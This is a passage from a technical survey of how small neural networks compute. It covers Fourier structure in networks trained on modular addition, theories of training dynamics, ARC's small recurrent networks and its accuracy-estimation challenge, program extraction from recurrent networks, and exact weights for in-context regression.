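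The easiest prediction to test is that other kinds of network will also learn waves. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a state vector at each step. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one with a state of 256 numbers on 30% of the table for p = 113. The same six of the 56 possible frequencies dominated its embedding, states and output matrix, although the design did not force them to agree. The output matrix had 12 significant directions, two for each frequency. Along these directions, the final state followed cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) with relative errors of 0.3% to 1.7%.

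Removing any one of the six frequencies from the output matrix left accuracy at 99.4% or more. Accuracy fell to 87.3% with three removed, 28.3% with four removed and chance with all six removed. Other runs, trained on up to 70% of the table, used six to eight frequencies.

This confirms the waves but not the prediction about neurons. Rangamani analyzed directions in the weight matrices, and a single direction outside the output matrix often mixed frequencies, such as 47 and 29. The step that multiplies the waves also remains unexplained. The network uses tanh, an S-shaped activation function. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports that two-layer networks with tanh generalise poorly on this task because tanh has no squared term near zero. The recurrent network must form its products in some other way, perhaps through its repeated steps or the normalisation of its last state, and Gromov's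 formula gives no weights for such a network.

A closer match comes from a transformer in which addition is only one step of the task. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, used sequences such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19, with addition modulo 59, so the answer here is 36. The transformer has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP with 512 neurons. It works in three steps:

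1. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up the name of its variable, and the final position picks up the two items to be added.
2. In the second layer, the final position uses the names to find the assigned numbers.
3. The MLP adds the two numbers, in the same way whether they came from variables or stood in the sum directly.

Exoo and colleagues tested whether the MLP's inputs have the form given by Gromov's formula, one wave in n plus one wave in m. In the one neuron they show, number 70, the input matches the formula at frequency 11 almost perfectly over all pairs. When they extracted the addition circuit from the network and ran it on all 3,481 pairs, it got all but two right (99.94%).

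This is good evidence that the formula can describe a component of a larger network. It is incomplete evidence for matched phases because the comparison covers a neuron's input weights but not its output weights. The detailed analysis also covers only one training run.

### Which frequency a neuron ends up with

Predicting a particular neuron's frequency requires its starting weights. He and colleagues derived a rule for two-layer networks with squaring neurons, one set of input weights for both numbers and very small starting weights, trained on the whole table. A random list of starting weights contains every frequency. For each frequency in a neuron, let α and φ be the height and phase of the wave in the input weights, and β and ψ those of the wave in the output weights. The phase mismatch is D = 2φ − ψ, which is zero when the phases match. Early in training, these quantities change at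 approximately the following rates:

- α grows at the rate 2pαβ cos D.
- β grows at the rate pα² cos D.
- D shrinks at the rate p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

(He and colleagues print a minus sign between the two terms in the last rate, but their equations for the separate phases give a plus.)

How fast a frequency's heights and phases change depends only on their own current values, so the frequencies in a neuron grow independently. A smaller phase mismatch makes the heights grow faster, and larger heights make the mismatch shrink faster. This feedback turns a small early lead into a large one. He et al. call this a lottery in which each frequency's starting values are its ticket.

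In this example, one neuron has three frequencies whose waves all start at the same height κ, with mismatches of 10, 60 and 120 degrees. Solving the equations gives these values of β, in multiples of κ, with time in units of 1/(pκ).

| Time | Mismatch 10° | Mismatch 60° | Mismatch 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 1.22 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 2.30 | 1.91 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 4.06 | 2.91 | 1.38 |
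| 0.6 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 1.76 |

The third frequency shrinks at first, because cos D is negative until the mismatch D falls below 90 degrees. The second frequency has a mismatch of only 4 degrees by time 0.4, but it is already smaller than the first and stays smaller. In these equations, the first frequency grows without limit shortly after time 0.62. In a real network, the approximation fails before that, once the weights are no longer small.

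He and colleagues prove that the frequency with the smallest mismatch wins if all heights start equal. Ordinary random weights do not give equal heights, and a small difference can change which frequency wins. In the example, the frequency with a mismatch of 60 degrees would win if both its waves started about 8% higher than the others. The one with 120 degrees would need a lead of about 44%. With normally distributed starting weights, the heights vary by about half their average, so height will often decide the outcome. To predict a neuron's frequency, one therefore has to solve the equations with its actual starting values.

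He and colleagues checked the rule by following all the frequencies in one neuron and by varying the starting values. As expected, frequencies that started with larger heights and smaller mismatches ended with larger heights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* provides a more direct test by comparing a real network, which uses a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, with a simplified model of its early training that starts from the same weights. About half of the network's 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of those, the model had the same dominant frequency.

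This is a real prediction about individual neurons, but an easy one. With p = 7 there are only three frequencies, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The test covers only about 25 neurons and uses the whole table, so it doesn't show how well the rule works when the network has to generalise.

The simplified model also shows how weight decay selects neurons. When weights are small, their growth is proportional to a product of two weights, while decay is proportional to a single weight. Below some size, decay is therefore stronger and the neuron shrinks to zero. In the experiments with p = 113, most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew had one dominant frequency.

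### From one neuron to a whole network

Neurons barely interact while their weights are small, so the rule for one neuron also leads to a prediction about the whole network. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues extended the theory to every finite group. They again assume squaring neurons and training on the whole table, and keep the length of each neuron's weight lists fixed while their directions change. Under these conditions, each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation with probability one. For modular addition, this means a single frequency, and every frequency is equally likely.

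With 512 neurons and p = 113, the chance that at least one frequency has no neuron is then about 0.6%. Yet the recurrent network uses only six of the 56 frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues' transformers used three to five. The two-layer network with p = 23 described earlier does use all 11 of its frequencies, as predicted. Something the theory leaves out, such as weight decay or a trainable embedding shared by all neurons, must therefore remove most frequencies in the other networks. Rangamani likewise objects that exact constructions use every frequency and do not explain why trained networks need so few.

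A similar gap appears in the smaller waves. He and colleagues calculated that a ReLU neuron that starts with frequency k should pick up a little of the multiples of k, in amounts that fall with the square of the multiple. In their experiment, a neuron with frequency 1 gained some of frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights, and of 2 and 3 in its output weights. (Their theorem restricts the output weights to odd multiples, but the experiment shows this pattern in the input weights. The experiment is probably right, because the slope of ReLU switches between 0 and 1 and such a square wave contains only odd multiples.)

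In Yip and colleagues' transformers, however, the smaller waves at twice the main frequency must be in the neurons' inputs, judging by their effect on the logits. A theory in which each neuron develops separately cannot explain waves that correct the whole network's errors.

### Other tasks and other groups

A theory of training can also suggest which patterns to look for in a task that nobody has analyzed. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, from October 2026, derives waves from the training data instead of assuming that they matter. For each first number, it defines a matrix of how often each second number occurs with each answer. In the early equations, these matrices determine how a neuron's weights influence one another. For modular addition, the matrices shift a list by a fixed number of places, and waves are the lists that keep their shape under every shift.

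The second task is exclusive or (XOR), which compares two numbers from 0 to 63 bit by bit in binary. Here the calculation gives lists of +1 and −1 instead of waves. Each list h corresponds to a selection of the six bits, and its entry h(a) is +1 if an even number of the selected bits of a are 1, and −1 otherwise. These lists satisfy h(a XOR b) = h(a) · h(b), so the network again needs products.

An exact solution can form them in the same way as Mohamadi and colleagues' construction for addition:

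1. For each list except the constant one, take two squaring neurons, with inputs h(a) + h(b) and h(a) − h(b).
2. The difference between their outputs is 4h(a)h(b), which equals 4h(a XOR b).
3. Multiply this by h(c) for each candidate answer c, and add up the results over the 63 lists.

Together, the 126 neurons give the right answer a score of 252 and every other answer a score of −4. The trained network did develop neurons dominated by one such list, and each neuron had the same list in both sets of input weights and in the output weights.

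This prediction, made before training, concerns the form the weights will take on a new task. XOR is also a group operation, and the ±1 lists are its irreducible representations, so the prediction is less surprising than it looks. Chughtai and colleagues' earlier proposal about groups would have led to the same lists. A task that is not a group operation would be a harder test of the method.

The representations that networks learn are also a clear case of explanation after the fact. Besides the standard representation, S5 has one that multiplies each standard matrix by −1 if the permutation is odd. Both use 4 × 4 matrices, but trained networks learn the standard one more often. Wu and colleagues' formula suggests a reason. It requires one neuron for every pair of vectors in a ρ-set, which is a set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. The standard representation has a ρ-set of five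 vectors, one for each object, so it needs 25 neurons. In the other representation, swapping objects 1 and 2 sends the vector for object 3 to its negative, so the ρ-set must contain all five vectors and their negatives, which requires 100 neurons.

This count requires only the formula, but we already knew which representation networks learn more often. Applying the count to another group before training networks on it would give a prediction. For S4, the standard representation requires the four corners of a tetrahedron, or 16 neurons. The other representation consists of the rotations of a cube and requires at least the six face centres, or 36 neurons. If the number of neurons is what matters, networks trained on S4 should also learn the standard representation more often, though probably by a smaller margin.

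The explanation also lacks a mechanism. In He and colleagues' theory for groups, each neuron converges to a representation independently of the others, so the number of neurons needed for a complete set cannot affect which representation it converges to. That number could matter later, for example if weight decay removes incomplete sets, but showing this would require a theory of that later stage.

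The same theory explains part of Wu and colleagues' formula. It implies that each list of weights has the form b · ρ(x)a and that the lists within a neuron match. It does not explain why different neurons would share the vector a, and in some of the networks with poor bounds, the neurons did not share it.

### A neuron that settles on no frequency

Not every neuron trained on modular addition ends up with one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, August 2026) shows that this is so even for a network with a single ReLU neuron. Such a network cannot learn the whole addition table, but its weights can still be studied as they train. Memana considers training on the whole table without weight decay, for any prime p of at least 5.

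In one example with p = 5, both lists of input weights start at (0.5, −1, −1, −1, −1) and the output weights start at (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

1. The neuron is active only for 0 + 0, where its input is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For every other pair, the sum is negative, so the neuron outputs zero.
2. The right answer to 0 + 0 is 0, but the output weight for 0 is negative. The neuron therefore makes the right answer less likely.
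3. Training raises that output weight and also lowers the neuron's two active input weights. With these starting values, the input reaches zero before the output weight has caught up with the others.
4. The neuron is now inactive for every pair, so no example changes its weights any more. Both input lists stay at (0, −1, −1, −1, −1).

Apart from a constant, the final list has a single nonzero entry, so each of the two frequencies here has half of the total. With p = 113, each of the 56 frequencies would have less than 2%.

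The same thing happens from all starting weights close enough to these, so random starting weights have a nonzero chance of leading to it. An appendix, which the language model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited, adds a second kind of failure, in which the neuron stays active for one pair and its weights grow forever as it memorises that entry. The appendix also extends the first result to ordinary gradient descent with fixed steps.

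The counterexample refutes the general claim but probably matters little in practice. Memana proves only that the probability is positive. With random weights centred on zero, each pair has an even chance of activating the neuron, so a start with one active pair out of 12,769 would be extremely rare. A neuron that has become inactive also does no harm to the other neurons' outputs. The result does not cover Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size for each weight, or smooth activation functions that are positive everywhere.

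The counterexample also does not contradict the theorems about single frequencies, because it falls outside their conditions. A squaring neuron has no range of inputs in which it is inactive. Morwani and colleagues' theorem on the largest margin requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113, and some results may require even more. For example, a proof by He and colleagues shows that the phases spread evenly only in the limit of infinitely many neurons. A network of 512 neurons with p = 113 has about nine per frequency, which is enough only if their phases are well chosen.

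### Order, timing and the amount of data

The order in which features appear is sometimes easier to predict than when they appear. Kunin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, developed a theory of two-layer networks that start from very small weights. Inactive neurons slowly turn towards the most useful feature still missing, then one group grows quickly and the loss drops, and the process repeats. For modular addition with squaring neurons, the theory predicts that frequencies appear in order of their strength in the input encoding, strongest first. Most of this research uses one-hot inputs, which contain every frequency equally, so the rule gives no order for them.

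Exoo and colleagues observed an order of learning at a larger scale. Their transformer learned to add in roughly the first 5,000 steps and to look up variables soon afterwards, when its accuracy jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400. Between steps 14,500 and 16,000, it corrected its errors on one variable in positions not seen in training. A second run showed the same two jumps at different times.

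They used Gromov's construction to explain part of this. They calculated the first training step for the second attention layer in a simplified transformer whose MLP has the exact weights. The largest term in that step is the connection between a variable and its assigned number. This calculation is possible because the exact solution gives the MLP's response to every input. But it assumes that the network can already add, so it explains how the look-up develops after addition but not why addition comes first.

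Some features of training can be predicted from the data without a formula for the weights. For instance, networks learn randomly mislabelled examples faster than correct ones at the very start. Liu and Lu observed this but did not explain it. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, two examples strengthen each other early on if they share an input number and an answer. This never happens in a correct addition table, because no answer occurs twice in a row or column. If a tenth of the labels are random, a mislabelled example shares an input number and an answer with about two other examples on average, and a correct one with about 0.2.

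Another example, from He and colleagues, is a network trained on 75% of the table for p = 23. Its test accuracy rose to about 70% while it was still only memorising, because it uses the same weights for both numbers. Once it has memorised 3 + 4, it also gets 4 + 3 right, and about 72% of the unseen pairs are mirror images of training pairs. One could have calculated this plateau before the run.

Nobody can yet make such predictions for grokking itself. He et al. describe a sequence similar to the one Nanda et al. found, ending with a stage in which weight decay alone slowly cleans up what is left. In their run, this last stage began around step 10,000, a number they read off the curves rather than derived from their theory.

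The training loss may also give no warning that a network is about to generalize. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (October 2026) trained 20 ReLU networks with p = 31 and decided in advance to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. In every run, the training loss varied by less than 8% during this period and the network kept getting all training pairs right, while its accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted new output weights to the hidden neurons, using only the training pairs. With these weights, accuracy on unseen pairs reached 90% over 3,000 updates earlier than it did with the network's own output weights.

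They also measured how much of the neurons' activity depends only on a + b, and this share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Even in the exact largest-margin solution with squaring neurons, the share is only 0.4 because of the by-products. This value is only a rough reference for ReLU networks, but the comparison shows that a network can generalise well while its neurons are still far from the ideal.

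Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that accuracy can rise while the loss stays nearly flat, but only from starting weights that they construct. They do not prove that a network with random starting weights ever reaches such a state. Unusually, their training method takes steps of fixed length, apart from weight decay, however small the gradient is. This keeps the weights moving when the loss is flat, so the timing of the rise in accuracy may differ under ordinary training.

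Gromov's formula also cannot predict how much data a network needs, because its weights are the same whichever pairs are in the training data. Exoo and colleagues trained transformers on different shares of the 3,481 pairs. After 30,000 steps, the networks needed about 25% of the pairs, or some 870, to add the rest correctly. The 25% figure applies to one architecture and one length of training, and networks that fail after 30,000 steps might still succeed with more training.

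## Small networks on tasks without symmetry

So far, every exact solution that trained networks come close to has relied on symmetry. A symmetry of a task is a change to the inputs and the answer that keeps a correct answer correct. In modular addition, adding s to the first number, t to the second and s + t to the answer turns one correct sum into another. With the right s and t, this change can turn any pair of inputs into any other pair.

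Symmetry does three jobs in those solutions:

- It supplies the basis in advance. Waves keep their shape when the numbers shift, so a researcher knows to look for frequencies before seeing any weights.
- It makes by-products cancel exactly, as in the 18-neuron network for p = 5.
- It lets one check stand for all inputs. In the same network, one forward pass gives the margin for every pair.

Without symmetry, a researcher has to find a useful basis in the trained weights, measure how well the errors cancel, and divide the inputs into cases. But few tasks have no symmetry at all. Even the short proofs about networks that find the largest of K numbers could skip most lists, because the order of a list hardly matters. When an exact account succeeds on a less regular task, it is worth checking whether a weaker symmetry made it possible.

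### A network with ten weights

AlgZoo, which ARC released in January 2026, contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on four kinds of task. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, the answer is the first position.

This task has a symmetry too, since reordering the numbers reorders the answer in the same way. But a recurrent network treats early and late positions differently, so its weights need not share the symmetry. At each step it computes

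new state = ReLU(W · old state + v · x)

where x is the latest number and the state starts at zero. After the last number, an output matrix turns the state into one logit per position.

The smallest network has two neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. ARC wrote down weights of 1 and −1 that solve this task perfectly:

1. After the first number, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀).
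2. After the second number, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).
3. The logit of the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which is x₁ − x₀. The logit of the second position is x₀ − x₁.

For 3 followed by 5, the state is (3, 0) and then (2, 0). The logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong when the numbers come from a standard normal distribution. To explain this error rate, ARC first rescaled the neurons. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the output. Every ReLU network has this symmetry in its weights, whatever its task.

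Let Δ be the logit of the second position minus that of the first. It should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. Lines through the origin divide the (x₀, x₁) plane into six wedges, and within each wedge Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for positive numbers a₀ and a₁. In four of the wedges, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that Δ has the right sign. The other two contain the diagonal x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal there.

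An example with made-up weights shows how they can be. Suppose that one neuron computes x₁ − 0.9x₀ and the other computes 1.2x₀ − x₁. Neither is the right difference, but the output weights can combine them into

Δ = −2(x₁ − 0.9x₀) + (1.2x₀ − x₁) = 3x₀ − 3x₁

The neurons' errors cancel because the output weights have the right ratio. No symmetry guarantees that ratio, so ARC had to measure it. In the trained network, a₀ and a₁ agree to within about one part in 2,048 in both wedges.

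The error rate follows from this mismatch, which tilts the boundary between the two answers by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge, or 1/2,048 in total. A full turn is 2π radians, so about one pair in 12,900 falls on the wrong side, which is very close to the measured rate. Converting the angle to an error rate does use symmetry. The network has no biases, so doubling both numbers only doubles the logits, and all pairs along a ray get the same answer. The normal distribution is also the same in every direction, so the share of pairs in an angle is that angle's share of a full turn.

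ARC's count of the surprise in this explanation is as follows:

| Check on the weights | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights exceeds 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| a₀ and a₁ nearly equal, in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The second row seems to follow from the first, since in those wedges a recurrent weight alone determines which coefficient is larger, so 36 bits may be enough. ARC considers about 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. It therefore regards the network as fully understood. More than half of the bits are used to specify a cancellation that would have needed no bits if a symmetry had guaranteed it.

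### From 32 weights to 432

The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers and gets 98.5% of sequences right. Its 32 weights already produce so many cases that ARC doesn't consider checking them one by one a good explanation. ARC again relied partly on symmetry, this time using approximate symmetries it found in the weights after training to treat several cases as one. The resulting accuracy estimates are about as efficient as random sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure here. The analysis also led to a hand-built network with 99.99% accuracy.

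With 16 neurons and ten numbers, the network has 432 weights and an accuracy of 95.3%. Each neuron can be active or inactive at each step, so the number of possible cases grows exponentially with sequence length. At 32 bits each, the weights hold at most 13,824 bits, which is also an upper limit on the bits of optimisation. An explanation that uses one bit per case would exceed this limit after about 14,000 cases.

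ARC therefore looked for neurons with a recognisable function. Five neurons have few strong connections, with weights close to 0, 1 or −1. At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of its own and neuron 4's previous values, and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − that sum). Their new values add up to the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. The other three neurons build on neurons 2 and 4. The last column gives the neurons' values after the network has read 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1, if the weights are exactly 0, 1 and −1.

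| Neuron | What it computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest number before the latest one | 1.2 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds neuron 2 | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number of all, minus the latest | 1.1 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the number one step back (0.3) | 1.1 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the number two steps back (1.2) | 0.4 |

Adding the latest number back to the last three values gives 1.2, 1.2 and 0.5. Leaving out 0.3 doesn't change the maximum, but leaving out 1.2 lowers it to 0.5, the second-largest number.

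ARC extended this idea to a hand-built network of 22 neurons that computes, for each of the ten positions, the maximum of the numbers in the other nine. Its accuracy is 99%. The remaining errors may come mostly from sequences whose second-largest number is negative, because each maximum also includes 0 and so misses that number. These sequences make up 11 of every 1,024, or about 1.1%.

The hand-built network comes close to an exact weight solution for the task, but it explains little of the trained network. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it cannot be a noisy copy of the hand-built one, which has 22. Most of its neurons have no known counterpart in the hand-built network, and most of the 11 neurons outside the group are densely connected to the rest. The weights in the group are only approximately 0, 1 and −1, and nobody has worked out how the resulting errors affect the answer.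 For modular addition, Gromov's formula was useful because trained networks come close to it. Here, ARC has weights that solve the task better than the trained network does, but it still cannot deduce the trained network's accuracy.

ARC has issued a public challenge to estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network from its weights, with an error no larger than random sampling gives for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on such a small network. One sequence takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 sequences take about 29 million and typically give the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. An estimate for one network could be right by luck, so ARC suggests averaging the error over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights.

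### Two attempts on the challenge

Two readers of ARC's post soon published partial analyses. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the input each neuron gets from the previous state is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far. The weights depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. This formula explains 99.2% of the variance overall, but closer to 95% in some subsets.

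ARC's account of neurons 1, 6 and 7 suggests a formula of this kind, because the maximum over all positions but one is the largest number, unless the omitted position holds it, in which case the maximum is the second-largest. The fit therefore supports ARC's account and extends it to neuron 8. The fit does not explain how the weights produce neuron 8's pattern, or how the network keeps track of where the second-largest number was.

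Keane instead simplified the inputs by setting every number except the two largest to zero. The network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its mistakes must come from interference by the other eight numbers. On these simplified sequences, the pattern of active neurons after a large number is quite stable. Once that pattern is fixed, the remaining steps are linear and combine into a single matrix. Each pair of positions for the two largest numbers has its own matrix, so there are 90 cases instead of exponentially many.

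The 90 matrices are a promising substitute for symmetry, because each one covers all the sequences that share a pattern. But Keane found the patterns by running the network, whereas ARC's challenge requires deducing them from the weights. The simplification also removes the interference that causes the errors, so the analysis would have to restore the other eight numbers to arrive at 95.3%. The challenge appears to still be open.

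### Estimates judged against sampling

ARC's approach no longer depends on finding neurons that people can interpret. ARC's goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025) is an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its weights and an explanation of their structure. ARC conjectures that for every architecture, some such algorithm is at least as accurate as random sampling in the same running time. The explanation can be up to as long as the list of weights, and it need not make sense to a person.

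The estimate has to be mechanistic, a term ARC illustrates with an example but does not define formally. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1 on each of 2ⁿ possible inputs. A rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output near 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1, assuming the other inputs behave the same way. A mechanistic estimate counts only the 100 known cases, so it stays at 100/2ⁿ until someone supplies a structural reason for the 1s.

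Knowing a network's structure helps most when estimating the probability of rare events. If a network fails only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, its failure rate is 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to detect a failure. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate their probabilities separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them.

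The clearest success so far concerns networks that have not been trained at all. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take multilayer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method estimates the average output of one particular network from that network's weights, in four steps:

1. Start with the known mean and variance of each input.
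2. Calculate how the first weight matrix changes these statistics. This step is ordinary linear algebra.
3. Estimate how the activation function changes them. For example, a ReLU neuron whose input has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 has an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.
4. Repeat for each layer. The means at the last layer are the estimate.

The activations are not exactly normal after the first layer, so the method also tracks higher-order statistics, called cumulants, up to some order K. For networks with n neurons per layer, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error target, their best method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling.

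They tested it on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer:

| Hidden layers | Compared with sampling at equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Better at low orders, worse once K reaches 4 |

The errors in the table are mean squared errors. The method does especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that many samples could detect, with a relative error below 30%.

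Symmetry also plays a part here, but it is statistical. Any rotation of a random weight matrix is as likely as the original, so no direction is special on average. Correlations between different neurons are typically only about 1/√n, so the terms that the method leaves out have little effect. ARC says its solutions to some related problems, such as estimating the permanent of a random matrix, rely on a symmetry of random functions.

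The result has several limits, most of which Wu and colleagues state. The proofs assume polynomial activation functions, although the experiments use ReLU and others. The advantage is in the number of arithmetic operations, but smaller operations currently take up most of the method's running time. Two problems remain open: whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep or narrow networks, and how to handle trained weights, which no longer behave like random ones. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked slightly less well than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once training changes the weights.

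The 432-weight network is narrow, recurrent and trained, so it lies outside the result in three ways. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random perceptrons, because they use the same weights at every step. For trained weights, ARC reports progress on one narrow case, a two-layer network with a very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer is trained. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) also describes tests on trained transformers with one to four layers. Estimates based on the networks' internals beat naive sampling at predicting rare outputs, though the best methods in that work still used samples and chose them more cleverly.

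In 2026 ARC launched a contest for better estimators, with prizes of at least $100,000, but it begins with random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". An ARC researcher wrote that year that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure in weights and using it in an estimate. He added that continued failure on such examples would be a serious warning sign.

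### Programs extracted from recurrent networks

Results from a different method look more encouraging. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained recurrent networks on 62 small tasks and tried to turn each network into a short Python program automatically. Their method, MIPS, succeeded on 32. It works in four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
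2. Simplify its weights without changing what it computes.
3. Replace the network's states with whole numbers or bits. If a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, they are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that update these numbers and produce the output.

The second step relies on a symmetry of the weights. If a network updates its state linearly, one can multiply the state by any invertible matrix and adjust the weights to compensate. Nothing in training therefore favors a simple version of the network, so MIPS converts it to a standard one. Without this step, the program for adding the last five numbers contained updates such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. With it, the program stored the last five numbers in five variables and added them.

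Grouping most of the tasks by type shows where the method works:

| Type of task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Return the current number or one from up to five steps back | 7 of 7 |
| Sum of the last few numbers, or of all so far | 7 of 7 |
| Bitwise NOT, AND, OR and XOR | 4 of 4 |
| Whether a count or sum is odd or even | 5 of 7 |
| Running sum modulo 3 to 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Adding numbers digit by digit, in base 2 to 7 | 1 of 6 |
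| Largest or smallest number so far | 0 of 2 |
| Most frequent number so far | 0 of 3 |
| Balanced brackets and palindromes | 0 of 2 |

The tasks in the first two rows are linear and account for 14 of the 32 successes. If a network is linear, its response to the sum of two sequences is the sum of its responses to each, so a few checks cover all inputs, as they do when a task has symmetry. Finding whether a sum is odd or even is addition modulo 2, the smallest case of modular addition. Much of MIPS's success therefore comes from tasks with a simple algebraic structure.

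However, a task's symmetry helps a method only if the method searches for the matching representation. MIPS failed on all five tasks of computing sums modulo 4 to 8, although these have the full symmetry of modular addition. One possible reason is that MIPS searches for grids and bits, whereas networks that add modulo p often arrange numbers on circles.

A failure also doesn't mean that the network has no readable algorithm. Michaud and colleagues report that many of the failures were narrow. They attribute some to noise that corrupts a few entries of a look-up table. They attribute the failures on the task of finding the most frequent number to networks that store continuous quantities. MIPS also failed on the running maximum, which ARC could read from two neurons of its 432-weight network.

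The overall rate of 32 in 62 is weak evidence about tasks in general, because Michaud and colleagues left out every task that the networks did not learn perfectly. A program is also a weaker result than a formula for the weights. They formally verified that the program for binary addition is correct for any two numbers, but they did not prove that the network matches the program on untested inputs.

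### Exact weights for regression

In-context linear regression comes closer to a formula for every weight on a task without a finite table of answers. Each prompt contains N examples of an unknown linear rule, yᵢ = w · xᵢ, followed by a new input x. The rule w changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer it from the examples. An attention layer without the usual softmax (the step that turns scores into proportions) can compute the prediction

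ŷ = x · A · (x₁y₁ + … + x_Ny_N) / N

where A is a fixed matrix that the weights determine. This is one step of gradient descent on the examples, starting from w = 0.

When inputs have d independent, standard normal coordinates and rules are drawn in the same way, the best A is exactly the identity matrix times N/(N + d + 1), where N is the number of examples. With 20 examples in five dimensions, the factor is 20/26, or about 0.77. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that training such a layer from suitable starting points leads to the best weights. No one has proved as strong a link between formula and training for Gromov's solution.

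Symmetry makes the formula short. Rotating all the inputs and the rule together changes nothing, so A must act the same way in every direction, which makes it a multiple of the identity. If the inputs vary more along some axes than others, A needs a separate number for each axis.

But the formula does not depend on symmetry. Write S for the mean of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ over the examples in one prompt. The best A is then the mean of S multiplied by the inverse of the mean of S². This holds for any input distribution, because the squared error is quadratic in A and involves only these two means. The solution depends mainly on linearity, so to get exact weights this way, a researcher has to leave out the non-linear steps that make ordinary networks hard to analyse.

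Here, a layer with exact weights still gives approximate answers. In the 20-input case, five independent examples are enough to determine w, but the best layer leaves about 23% of the variance in y unexplained. The weights are optimal only for that kind of layer.

### Attention weights for hidden states

In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) predicted the attention pattern and other parts of small transformers with softmax attention trained on data from a hidden Markov model. The process they mainly used has three interchangeable hidden states. At each step, it moves to each of the other two states with probability r and otherwise stays where it is.

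A symbol is evidence about the state at the moment it appears. After m steps, any preference it gives for one state over another has been multiplied by (1 − 3r)ᵐ. For r = 0.15, the factors for the first three steps are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17, and attention should fall off with distance in these proportions. This prediction only approximates ideal inference, because attention adds evidence that an ideal observer would multiply.

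This calculation depends on the symmetry between the states. An attention head gives each earlier position a single weight, so it must shrink all of that position's evidence by the same factor. This is enough when the states are interchangeable, but in a general hidden Markov model different parts of the evidence fade at different rates, which one head cannot reproduce. Even with three interchangeable states, the formula fails when r is greater than 1/3, because the factor 1 − 3r is then negative and softmax attention weights are never negative.

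### Brackets and the many networks that match them

Some tasks are hard to analyze because too many different sets of weights solve them. For example, a network may have to predict which closing bracket can come next in a text with several kinds of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] { }. A natural algorithm is to attend to the last bracket that is still open. If trained networks did this, one could write down weights that implement the algorithm and compare them with the trained ones.

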